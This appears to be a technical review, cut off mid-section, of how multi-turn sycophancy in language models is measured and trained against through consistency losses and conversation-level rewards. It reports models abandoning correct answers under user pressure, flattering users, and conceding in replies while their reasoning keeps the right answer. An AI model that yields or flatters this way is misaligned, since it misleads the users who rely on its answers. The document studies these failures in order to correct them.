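# Training language models against multi-turn sycophancy: per-turn consistency losses and conversation-level signals

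## Multi-turn sycophancy and how it is measured

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them against the evidence or its own better judgement. Researchers first studied it in single exchanges, where a user attaches a wrong opinion to a question and the model shifts its answer toward that opinion. In multi-turn sycophancy, the model starts with a sound answer and drifts over the conversation toward what the user wants to hear, although the user has given no new evidence. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) traces the tendency to training on human preferences, which can reward agreement with the user over accuracy. The problem drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints that it agreed with almost anything.

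Yielding and warranted updates look alike from the outside. Yielding means giving up a sound position under pressure that brings no new evidence. A warranted update is a change of position justified by new evidence, a valid argument or a changed premise.

Suppose a user is counting stock, has 17 boxes of 24 items, and asks for 17 × 24. The model correctly answers 408. For four more turns, the user insists that the answer is 418 without giving an argument. A model that ends on 418 has yielded. In a variant of the conversation, the user writes at the third turn that there were 18 boxes, not 17. The right answer is now 432, so moving to it is a warranted update and staying at 408 is an error. Unsupported pressure and a real correction can also occur in the same turn. If the user corrects the number of boxes but still insists on 418, the model should change its answer to 432 and still reject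 418.

### What later turns add

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. By the fifth turn of the stock example, that conversation contains four assertions of 418, and repeated pressure may have an effect even if a single assertion did not. The benchmarks below give different results on how much this pressure accumulates.

The model's own replies are part of the same text. If the third reply is "you may be right, I could have slipped", every later reply continues a conversation in which the assistant has already expressed doubt about 408. A further concession fits that conversation better than it would have fitted the original question, an effect that can't occur in a single exchange.

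Sycophancy is also harder to correct in longer conversations, because the cue that reveals what the user wants to hear is often spread through the request. In the one-turn request "I think it's 418. What is 17 × 24?", the cue is the first sentence, and deleting it turns the biased prompt into a clean prompt, the same request without the cue. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a team lead who is frustrated with a colleague over a missed deadline, suspects that the delay was deliberate and asks for a draft complaint. Here the user's wish is mixed with facts that the model needs, so removing everything that reveals it would leave little of the task.

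### The training ideas behind the two families

Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*. Given a history *h* (the conversation up to some point), the policy π assigns a probability π(*y* | *h*) to every possible reply *y*. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make some replies more likely and others less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning requires a target reply *y*\* worth imitating for every conversation history *h* in the training data. Training lowers the loss −log π(*y*\* | *h*), which is large when the model π gives the target a low probability.

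Reinforcement learning trains the model with a score instead of a target reply. The model produces a reply or a whole conversation, called a rollout, and a rule or a second model gives it a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring rollouts more probable. This training is on-policy because the rollouts come from the current model and not from a fixed dataset. It doesn't require anyone to write an ideal reply, but the model learns whatever earns a high score, including behavior that scores well only because of a mistake in the scoring.

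Both approaches make use of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*. In an invented example, a model answers the bare question with 408 with probability 0.95 and 418 with probability 0.05, and after four rounds of insistence the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The direction matters, since the divergence is about 0.33 (in natural logarithms) with the first distribution as *p* and about 0.56 with the second. Reinforcement learning commonly subtracts a KL term from the reward to keep the trained model close to the one it started from. The divergence can also serve as the training loss itself.

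One family of methods against sycophancy works on single replies. In *consistency training*, the developer pairs a biased context with a clean version and trains the model to answer the first as it answers the second. The model's reply to the clean version is the clean target, and a per-turn consistency loss measures how far each reply in the biased context is from that target. In the stock example, the clean prompt is the bare question, the clean target is 408, and the loss at the fourth turn is high if the reply has moved toward 418. Because the target comes from the model itself, the method doesn't need a judge of quality, and each reply gets its own correction. However, the method requires a clean version that keeps the evidence. If the developer removes the message about 18 boxes along with the insistence, the model learns to refuse a warranted update.

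The other family of methods scores whole conversations. A user simulator, a language model playing the user, talks with the model for several turns. A grader then reads the transcript and gives it one score, the *conversation-level reward*, which reinforcement learning uses to train the model. This approach needs no clean version, and a grader that sees the whole exchange can in principle reward 408 in one conversation and 432 in the other. But a single score for five replies doesn't show which of them earned it, and the grader may favour replies that please the user.

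### Counting changes of position

Any such method needs a test, and the simplest test counts how soon and how often a model changes sides. Hong and colleagues did this with SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations in which GPT-4o labels each reply for whether it keeps the expected position. Write the label at turn *t* of conversation *i* as $y_i^{(t)}$, with turns numbered from 0 to *T* − 1 and *T* = 5. *Turn of flip* is the average turn of the first departure:

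$$\mathrm{ToF}=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\min\{t: y_i^{(t)}\neq y_i^{\text{expected}}\}\right]$$

*Number of flips* counts the turns whose label differs from that of the turn before (the bars stand for the size of the set):

$$\mathrm{NoF}=\mathbb{E}_i\,\bigl|\{\,t\geq 1 : y_i^{(t-1)}\neq y_i^{(t)}\,\}\bigr|$$

The published turn-of-flip scores can be read as the number of turns a model holds out before giving in, from 0 to 5, where 5 means it never gives in. A model that answers 408 three times and then 418 twice has a turn of flip of 3 and one flip. A model that changes its answer at every turn flips four times over five turns.

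In 100 of the conversations, the model defends an assigned side in a debate while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement without giving an argument. Another 200 open with a request for advice that assumes a stereotype is true. The user then appeals in turn to personal experience, other people's experience, a study or article, and innate traits. The last 200 open with a question based on a false presupposition, which the user then defends.

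The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. In the debates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held out for 0.83 turns on average and flipped 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter model of the same series held out for 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times. Resistance in the debates did not carry over to other kinds of pressure. GPT-4o lasted 4.67 turns in the debates but only 1.23 against the stereotypes. Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy, which their debate data show most clearly for small models. Llama-3.1-8B kept its side after the first objection 94% of the time before instruction tuning and 45% after it, while the largest Qwen model did slightly better with tuning. They also tested whether models had let false presuppositions pass out of ignorance, by asking the models about those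 presuppositions directly. The models recognised 51 to 75% of them as false.

A flip count cannot tell yielding from a warranted update. Suppose the user corrects the number of boxes at the third turn and the model answers 432 from then on. That conversation scores a turn of flip of 2 and one flip, exactly like one in which the model caved in to 418 at the same point. The SYCON user never supplies a valid reason to change, so within the benchmark the confusion does no harm. It does harm as soon as someone applies the metric to ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues took 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through, ran them with GPT-5.6 Luna, and applied SYCON's judge and counting rules. The count registered a flip in 25 of them. In 14 of those, by the verdict of their own judge, the model had simply revised its position as it should. The count also missed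 nine conversations in which the model accommodated the user steadily without ever changing sides. (SYCON's judge was not built for such scenarios, and the comparison used the model's own first answer as the position to hold.)

Checking answers against the truth is only a partial test for sycophancy. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted each answer. The models moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, so they were not mostly correcting themselves. Even the changes to a right answer were not strictly warranted, because the user had offered nothing except disagreement.

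### How long a sound answer survives

Five scripted turns may be too easy a test. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a confident but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. At each turn, this simulated user reads the latest reply, picks one of 24 tactics (23 fallacies and plain pushback) and writes a one-sentence challenge with a new argument. A judge grades every reply from 4 (firm rejection of the false premise) to 0 (collapse). A reply counts as a collapse, which ends the run, only if it asserts the premise in the tested model's own voice as a general truth. The questions include 100 with a false presupposition and 100 with a stereotype.

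| Share of conversations that collapse (%), from Tang and colleagues | False presupposition, by turn 5 | False presupposition, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These are poor results for commercial models of 2026, and lack of knowledge explains little of them. Between 2 and 8% of the false-presupposition runs count as collapses because the first reply already lacked the correct position. In the other collapses, the model stated the correct position and later abandoned it. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of a sample of 100 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 served as judge and simulated user as well as being one of the models tested, so its own results deserve some caution.

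Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false presuppositions when tested with SYCON's fixed scripts and on 50% when tested with the full simulated user, which adapts to the model's replies.

It is harder to tell from the table whether pressure accumulates, because a cumulative failure rate can rise with more turns even if each new challenge is no more effective than the last. A more informative measure is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each further block of five turns. Calculated from the published rates, this share for Claude Sonnet 5 on false presuppositions is 34% in turns 6 to 10 and 7% in turns 21 to 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it is 27% and 17%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rises at first, and 86% of the conversations that survived turn 5 collapse by turn 10. The falling shares are what one would expect if the fragile answers collapse early and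 the sturdier ones remain. They are compatible with pressure accumulating on individual questions but do not demonstrate it.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, find that when models give in to a user, they usually do so at the first push. They ran eight models with reasoning switched off on 200 items, each under 13 kinds of pressure. The user asks a neutral question and then pushes one answer for three turns in fixed, increasingly direct wording. Their main measure is adoption, the share of conversations in which the last reply endorses the pushed answer, excluding those where the first reply already did. Of 2,453 adoptions, 84% first appeared right after the first push. Questions of personal choice raise that figure, with a share of at least 92% for every model. Models can also take back a concession. In conversations where the user's mood shifted,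 GPT-5.6 Luna had dropped its endorsement by the last turn in 56.5% of the cases where it had conceded earlier, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 55.9%. Tang and colleagues likewise report that a weakened position does not reliably predict a later collapse. It is plausible that a model's own concessions lead it to concede further, but these data give only modest support for that.

The two studies also got different results for emotional appeals. In SPINE, the model weakened its position after 44.3% of turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% for plain pushback. Yang and colleagues found that emotional framing added nothing, with 13.2% adoption compared with 15.0% for plain repetition. Their comparison is cleaner because they changed only the sentence before the push, whereas SPINE's simulated user picks its tactic based on how the conversation is going. But their emotional appeal was very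 weak, just "I feel hopeless about this", and a fluent, tailored one might well have more effect.

The kind of question matters far more in Yang and colleagues' results. Adoption was 1.3% on simple facts, which the model can check in one step. On logic puzzles, it rose from 6.4% when a single clue refuted the pushed answer to 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On personal choices with no right answer, such as a warm bath or a slow walk, it was 77.0%, ranging from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

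On the hard puzzles, the researchers separated two behaviours that most scores combine. A *flip* is adoption on a puzzle that the model reliably solves without pressure, and *deference* is adoption on one it cannot solve. Models flipped in 3.5% of conversations and deferred in 35.5%. Only flips count as yielding as defined above, because a model that defers has no sound answer to give up. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort, adoption on puzzles and equations fell to zero for both. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5 still endorsed the user's option in 25.2% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 90%.

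SPINE points to a different cause. In the collapses where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before its reply), the trace still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of cases, depending on model and scenario, even though the reply conceded it. Both findings can be true, because a stubborn user who keeps arguing about traffic lights poses a different problem from a seven-by-seven logic grid. A training method that fixes one may not fix the other.

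Neither benchmark can be used to distinguish yielding from a warranted update, because the user in SPINE is always mistaken, and in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* the answer being pushed is wrong whenever the question has a right answer. A model that never changed its answer would score very well on both.

### Separating firmness from coldness

Of the four benchmarks, only FIGS has a rule for warranted updates. Under rule S1.a, a model fails if it shifts from a supported position because of insistence, distress or status alone. Under S1.b, it fails if it does not revise a position when new facts or reasoning warrant it. In the deadline case, the model should keep its verdict when told "I need you to take my side" but change it when given a verified message in which the colleague admits sabotage. Five more rules cover other forms of sycophancy, including uneven weighing of evidence and undeserved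 praise.

The benchmark has a second axis, *calibrated validation*, with three rules on whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and leaves the user's decisions to the user. The benchmark scores this axis separately because many tests treat sympathy as a symptom of sycophancy, so a model can improve its score on them by responding coldly. Pulipaka and colleagues call this outcome the paternalism trap.

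Each of the 500 scenarios has five user messages and five replies. A simulated user follows a plan but reacts to what the model writes, and a judge scores the whole transcript from 1 (pass) to 4 on both axes. The table gives the share of failures (scores of 2 or more) under an ordinary system prompt and one that tells the model to put accuracy first.

| Failures (%), from Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt | Validation, ordinary prompt | Validation, accuracy prompt |
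|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |

The most common failure was giving in to pressure alone, which happened in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed nearly all of them. Under the ordinary prompt, about two thirds of the failing conversations got the mildest failing score, which covers problems such as a single exaggerated compliment in an otherwise sound reply.

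The absolute rates do not estimate how often models fail real users, because Pulipaka and colleagues made the scenarios hard by design. They built each one twice and preferred the version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, which also puts that model at some disadvantage in the results. Their judge matches human scores about as well as people match one another. On an older test, however, changing the grader more than halved the number of failures counted in identical answers.

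No model broke the rule on warranted updates in any of the 16 runs. This confirms that FIGS does not penalize a model for changing its mind with good reason. FIGS should also detect when training has made a model too stubborn to do so, but no one has shown this yet.

The accuracy prompt, a single instruction, removed most of the measured sycophancy from all eight models but also made them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues then hand-tuned a third prompt against their own rules. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models they tried, from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash for example, without increasing validation failures. A training method therefore has to beat prompting, which requires no training, on both sycophancy and validation failures. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as the training reward, because a model would learn the judge's interpretation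 of the ten rules instead of the behaviour the rules are meant to capture. They release FIGS only as a held-out test.

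## Training each reply to match an unbiased reply

If a model answers 408 when nobody mentions 418, a developer can use that answer as the training target for prompts that do mention 418. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often wrote a step-by-step argument for whichever answer the user had suggested and almost never mentioned the suggestion. Later methods still pair a clean prompt with a biased one. Some compare internal states instead of replies, and one lets the model write its own reply to the biased prompt and then corrects that reply.

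### Copying the clean reply

To apply BCT, the developer samples a reply *y*\* from the untrained model π₀ to a clean prompt *x*. The developer then adds a cue, which gives the biased prompt *x̃*, and fine-tunes the model to give *y*\* in response to *x̃*. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, where *j* numbers the tokens of the reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_j \log \pi_\theta\!\left(y^*_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y^*_{<j}\right)$$

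BCT uses the supervised loss from the previous section, but the prompt and the target reply come from different versions of the same request. For example, the model reads "I think it's 418. What is 17 × 24?" and learns to produce the working and answer it gave when asked only the question. If that answer was wrong, such as 398, the model learns to repeat it. BCT therefore doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it only teaches the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

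Chua and colleagues built 10,000 such pairs from multiple-choice questions, half of them with step-by-step reasoning in the reply. They picked the user's suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned a new bias against whatever answer the user suggests. They also had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. Training with the full set reduced other biases by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. To protect the model's general abilities, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples.

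Their measure, the *biased reasoning rate* (BRR), is the probability of choosing a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushes it, minus the probability of choosing it anyway:

$$\mathrm{BRR}=P(\text{pushed answer}\mid\tilde{x})-P(\text{pushed answer}\mid x)$$

On question sets outside the training data, BCT cut this rate from 23% to 3%. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on its own replies to clean prompts, and its rate was 16%. Across eight kinds of bias not included in training, BCT cut the average rate from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control.

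In one of those eight, the model gives a correct answer, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model reasons about the question again. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in 50% of these conversations before training and in 17% after BCT, so single-turn training can carry over to a follow-up turn. However, the control also changed its answer less often, in 39% of conversations, and the user challenged the model only once and gave no argument.

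BCT was much less effective when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, reducing the bias only from 67% to 59%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most other cues only draw it toward an answer. SPINE's simulated user gives a new argument at every turn, so this result is probably a better guide to how BCT alone would perform there than the results for other cues.

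BCT also lowered accuracy on tasks where the model has to do something that looks like a mistake, such as repeating a text with its errors intact. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore instructions that merely seem misleading. The equivalent failure in the stock conversation would be to ignore the message about 18 boxes, but they didn't test such corrections.

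### Matching internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the comparison inside the model. A language model processes text in layers. At each token position it holds a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes these vectors on the biased prompt resemble those on the clean prompt. Writing $z_{\theta,j,l}$ for the vector at position *j* and layer *l*, the loss is a mean squared (L2) distance:

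$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{j\in S,\;l}\,\bigl\|\,z_{\theta,j,l}(\tilde{x})-z_{\theta_0,j,l}(x)\,\bigr\|^2$$

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters before training. The clean vectors are constants, so training moves the biased vectors toward them. ACT uses no replies, and *S* is the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. In "I think it's 418. What is 17 × 24?", this shared suffix is the question. The model reads the question after the opinion, so 418 can affect its vectors there, and the loss trains the model to remove that effect. The opinion has no counterpart in the clean prompt, and early attempts to match every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

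Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching internal states could reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the clean prompt, saved its activations, and substituted them at every layer and prompt position while the model processed the biased prompt. This procedure, called activation patching, raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to 65%. The 86% is a rough ceiling for ACT on this model, and training with ACT reached only 64%.

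For their main experiment, they trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the question sets Chua and colleagues had used. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. One baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trained the model to make its clean reply more likely relative to its reply to the biased prompt. The other baseline, *stale data*, was supervised fine-tuning on the replies GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the 2024 experiments.

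| Sycophancy avoided (%), from Irpan and colleagues | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The margin of error is about ±1 point. BCT and ACT perform similarly throughout, gaining roughly 10 to 12 points on the three larger Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the least sycophantic before training, BCT gains 3 points and ACT makes no measurable gain. DPO does best on the smallest model but makes Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

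Training on stale data also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the ordinary exam from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. This is good evidence against copying a much weaker model, but weaker evidence for the general claim that a model should learn only from its own fresh replies. When Irpan and colleagues trained models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), they took the stale replies from the previous model generation, and the results were mixed.

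Despite their similar scores, the two methods changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. BCT pushed the clean and biased vectors further apart, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. A model can evidently give the same answer to both prompts without processing them alike. The ranking of the two methods is also unsettled. In a later comparison on five models, two relatives of ACT reduced single-turn sycophancy more than BCT did (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*).

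### Correcting the model's own reply

During BCT, each target token follows the earlier tokens of the clean reply, so the model gets no practice at continuing a reply that has already started to become sycophantic. In use, the model continues its own text, even when that text is sycophantic. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT).

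OPCT starts from two identical copies of the model. The *student* learns, and the *teacher* stays frozen. At each training step, the student reads the biased prompt and writes a reply *y*. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the clean prompt followed by the student's reply and gives a probability for each token. The training signal is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\delta_j=\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid\tilde{x},y_{<j})-\log\pi_0(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

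A large positive δ means that the student was much more likely to write this token than the teacher, and training makes the token less likely. The invented numbers from the previous section show how this works if the answer is a single token. Under pressure, the student gives 408 a probability of 0.6 and 418 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. If the student writes 418, δ is ln(0.4/0.05), or about 2.08, which is a heavy penalty. If it writes 408, δ is ln(0.6/0.95), or about −0.46, a mild reward. The average over the student's own replies is

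$$0.6\times(-0.46)+0.4\times 2.08\approx 0.56,$$

which is the KL divergence with the student's distribution as *p*, the "reverse" KL. BCT minimises the divergence in the other direction (0.33 in this example) plus a constant. The BCT loss is high when the model gives a low probability to clean replies. The OPCT loss is high when the model actually produces replies that would be improbable without the cue.

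The correction is limited because the teacher's probabilities also depend on the student's words. Once the student has written "since you're sure it's 418, the answer is", even a teacher with the clean prompt will probably favour 418 as the next token. Most of the useful signal should therefore fall on the tokens where the reply first shifts toward the user's opinion. Those tokens often mention that opinion, so the loss may also teach the model to hide the user's influence, which a later section discusses.

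Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 prompt pairs and tested them on 6,000 pairs made from other questions. They compared OPCT with a supervised version, BCT with one fixed teacher reply per question. The *sycophancy rate* is the share of biased prompts on which the model gives the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Results (%), from Han and colleagues | Sycophancy rate, untrained | Sycophancy rate, supervised | Sycophancy rate, OPCT | BRR, untrained | BRR, supervised | BRR, OPCT |
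|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The sycophancy rate understates the improvement because between 5 and 6 points of it are ordinary errors, where the model would have picked the same wrong answer anyway. The biased reasoning rate subtracts these errors. On that measure, OPCT removes about three quarters of the effect, and the supervised version removes a little over two fifths.

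The supervised version also badly damaged gpt-oss-20b, which lost between 15 and 35 points on tests of graduate-level science, instruction following and mathematics after training against sycophancy. OPCT kept it within about 7 points of its original scores. The two earlier studies had found little harm from BCT, but their set-ups were different. Chua and colleagues mixed in instruction-following data, while Han and colleagues describe training on the pairs alone. An earlier version of Han and colleagues' gpt-oss data also contained replies without a reasoning section, which made the model collapse until they removed those replies. Such details, rather than supervised training itself, may well explain part of the damage.

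When Han and colleagues used OPCT against jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B's score on the mathematics test also fell, from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as far as with the supervised version (57.4%). Sycophancy training with OPCT took about 48 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for the supervised runs. The experiment can't show how much of OPCT's advantage comes from training on the student's own text, because OPCT also reverses the direction of the divergence and samples four new replies per prompt.

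### Adding up the loss over a conversation

All the main sycophancy results above are single-turn. They come from multiple-choice questions with one cue in the prompt, and "Are you sure?" is the only follow-up turn among them. On paper, extending the losses to a conversation is simple. Let *h*ₜ be the conversation up to and including the user's message at turn *t*, and let *c*ₜ be a clean version of it (the next section deals with how to construct one). For a conversation of *T* turns, the per-turn losses add up:

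$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t(\theta;h_t),\qquad
\ell_t=\begin{cases}-\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid h_t),\;\; y^*_t\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c_t) & \text{(BCT)}\\[4pt] \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c_t)\bigr) & \text{(OPCT)}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model answers 408 twice, then writes "you may be right, I could have slipped", and then answers 418 twice. As long as the clean targets stay at 408, OPCT barely changes the first two replies, corrects the doubt in the third and penalises both concessions. A conversation-level reward would give all five replies a single score. The per-turn loss also needs no grader, so a grader's preference for pleasing replies can't distort it. But if the clean model flatters users even without a cue, training preserves that habit.

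The per-turn loss doesn't measure how a reply affects later turns. Suppose the clean model is equally likely to write "It's 408" and "It's 408, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68". The loss scores both replies the same, although showing the working might end the dispute, while the user might insist three more times after the bare answer. A small hedge can likewise add little to the loss at its own turn and still make a concession more likely two turns later.

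The gradient shows exactly what is missing. Let *J* be the expected value of the summed loss when the current model produces the conversation itself. Then

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\nabla\ell_t(\theta;h_t)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\ell_t\sum_{s<t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid h_s)\Bigr]$$

The left-hand term improves each reply given its history. The right-hand term makes earlier replies less likely if they led to high losses later. Per-turn training drops the right-hand term because it treats every history as a fixed input. Restoring it would amount to reinforcement learning, with later losses as penalties on earlier replies. The penalty would still measure only distance from the clean model, not whether the conversation went well for the user.

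### Histories from a dataset and from the model itself

The easiest source of conversation histories is a fixed dataset, where the assistant's replies come from another model or an earlier version of the model being trained. Once deployed, however, the model continues conversations that contain its own replies, including mistakes that may not appear in the dataset.

As an invented example, suppose a model concedes with probability 0.05 at each turn until its first concession, and with probability 0.6 at each turn after that, because its training data contained no conversations in which it had already conceded. Over five turns it concedes about 0.5 times on average, compared with 0.25 if the probability had stayed at 0.05. Over 25 turns it concedes about 7 times, compared with 1.25. The real gap may be smaller, since Yang and colleagues found that models often take back a concession unprompted.

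The closest thing to a test is an experiment on distressed replies rather than sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every reply of Gemma-3-27B-IT for 20 turns with neutral phrases such as "I don't think that's right, try again". The untrained model's replies became more and more distressed in tone. The researchers collected 1,868 histories that had led to a distressed reply and used BCT to train the model to answer each one as the untrained model answers the original question. In new conversations, the share of distressed replies at turn 20 fell from 62.4% to zero on everyday requests and from 89.3% to zero on puzzles.

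ACT failed in the same experiment, leaving 89.6% and 86.7%. Gautam and colleagues' explanation is that the clean prompt contains only the question, so the earlier replies and rejections have no clean counterpart to match. BCT avoids this problem because it needs only a target reply.

Fixed histories were good enough here, since the trained model stayed calm in conversations full of its own new replies. But the judge scored distress, not whether the model kept a correct answer. A calm tone suits almost any history, whereas the right response to a new argument depends on its content. The training also didn't clearly reduce sycophancy. Resistance to suggested wrong answers rose from 65.0% to 70.8%, but ordinary instruction tuning raised it to 74.0%. On a set of opinion questions, agreement with the user rose from 90.7% to 94.3%, about as much as with ordinary tuning.

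Han and colleagues tested a version of OPCT that is on-policy only within a single reply. In a conversational version, the current model would talk to a user simulator, and the loss would be computed at every turn. If the model concedes at turn 1, the loss at turn 2 trains it to recover from that concession. This addresses the mismatch in histories, but only for the kinds of pressure the simulator applies, and the model gets less practice at recovering as it concedes less often. The conversational version also does not restore the missing term in the gradient.

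It also makes a clean history for the teacher harder to construct, because the model has already said "you may be right". If that sentence stays in, the teacher may keep conceding, but if the developer deletes it, the student and the teacher are replying to different conversations.

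## Where the unbiased reply comes from in the middle of a conversation

In a single exchange, a developer can often get the unbiased target reply by deleting the sentence that gives the user's opinion. By the fourth turn of a conversation, that opinion may be in every user message, the model may have half agreed with it, and the user may have added facts that change the answer. The developer then has to edit the history to keep the facts, remove the pressure and deal with the model's own earlier replies.

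A harder version of the stock example has all of these problems at once. The user asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 408. At the second turn the user insists on 418, and the model replies "you may be right, I could have slipped". At the third turn the user says there were 18 boxes, not 17, but still insists on 418, and the model says it isn't sure. At the fourth turn the user repeats 418. A good fourth reply gives 432, rejects 418 and takes back the doubt about 408. There are at least four ways to build a target for that reply.

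### Asking the original question afresh

The simplest clean history is the user's opening message alone. The untrained model answers "What is 17 × 24?" in a new conversation, and that answer becomes the target for every later turn. The new conversation leaves out the model's concessions, so they can't affect the target. But it also leaves out the message about 18 boxes, so the target at the fourth turn is still 408 and training penalises the right answer.

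A developer can repair this by putting the facts into the new question, as in "There are 18 boxes of 24 items. How many items is that?", which makes the target 432. However, someone then has to decide at every turn which of the user's statements count as facts, and this is most of the difficulty. "My colleague agrees with me" is hardly evidence, but "My colleague counted the items and got 418" is some evidence, and a sensible model would at least ask whether a box was short.

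The fresh answer also responds to the wrong message. If the user has just written "I've told you three times now", a reply that starts the multiplication from the beginning is correct but odd. OPCT could make this worse because it penalises words that are unlikely under the teacher. A teacher given only the opening question will assign a low probability to "I can see why you expected 418", so the loss discourages acknowledging the user's view as well as conceding to it. This could push a model toward the coldness that FIGS measures on its validation axis.

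### Editing out the user's opinions

A developer can instead keep the conversation and edit the user's side of it. Write *u*ₛ for the user's message at turn *s*, *ũ*ₛ for the same message without the opinion, and *y*ₛ for the model's reply. The clean history is then

$$c_t=(\tilde u_0,\,y_0,\,\tilde u_1,\,y_1,\,\dots,\,\tilde u_t)$$

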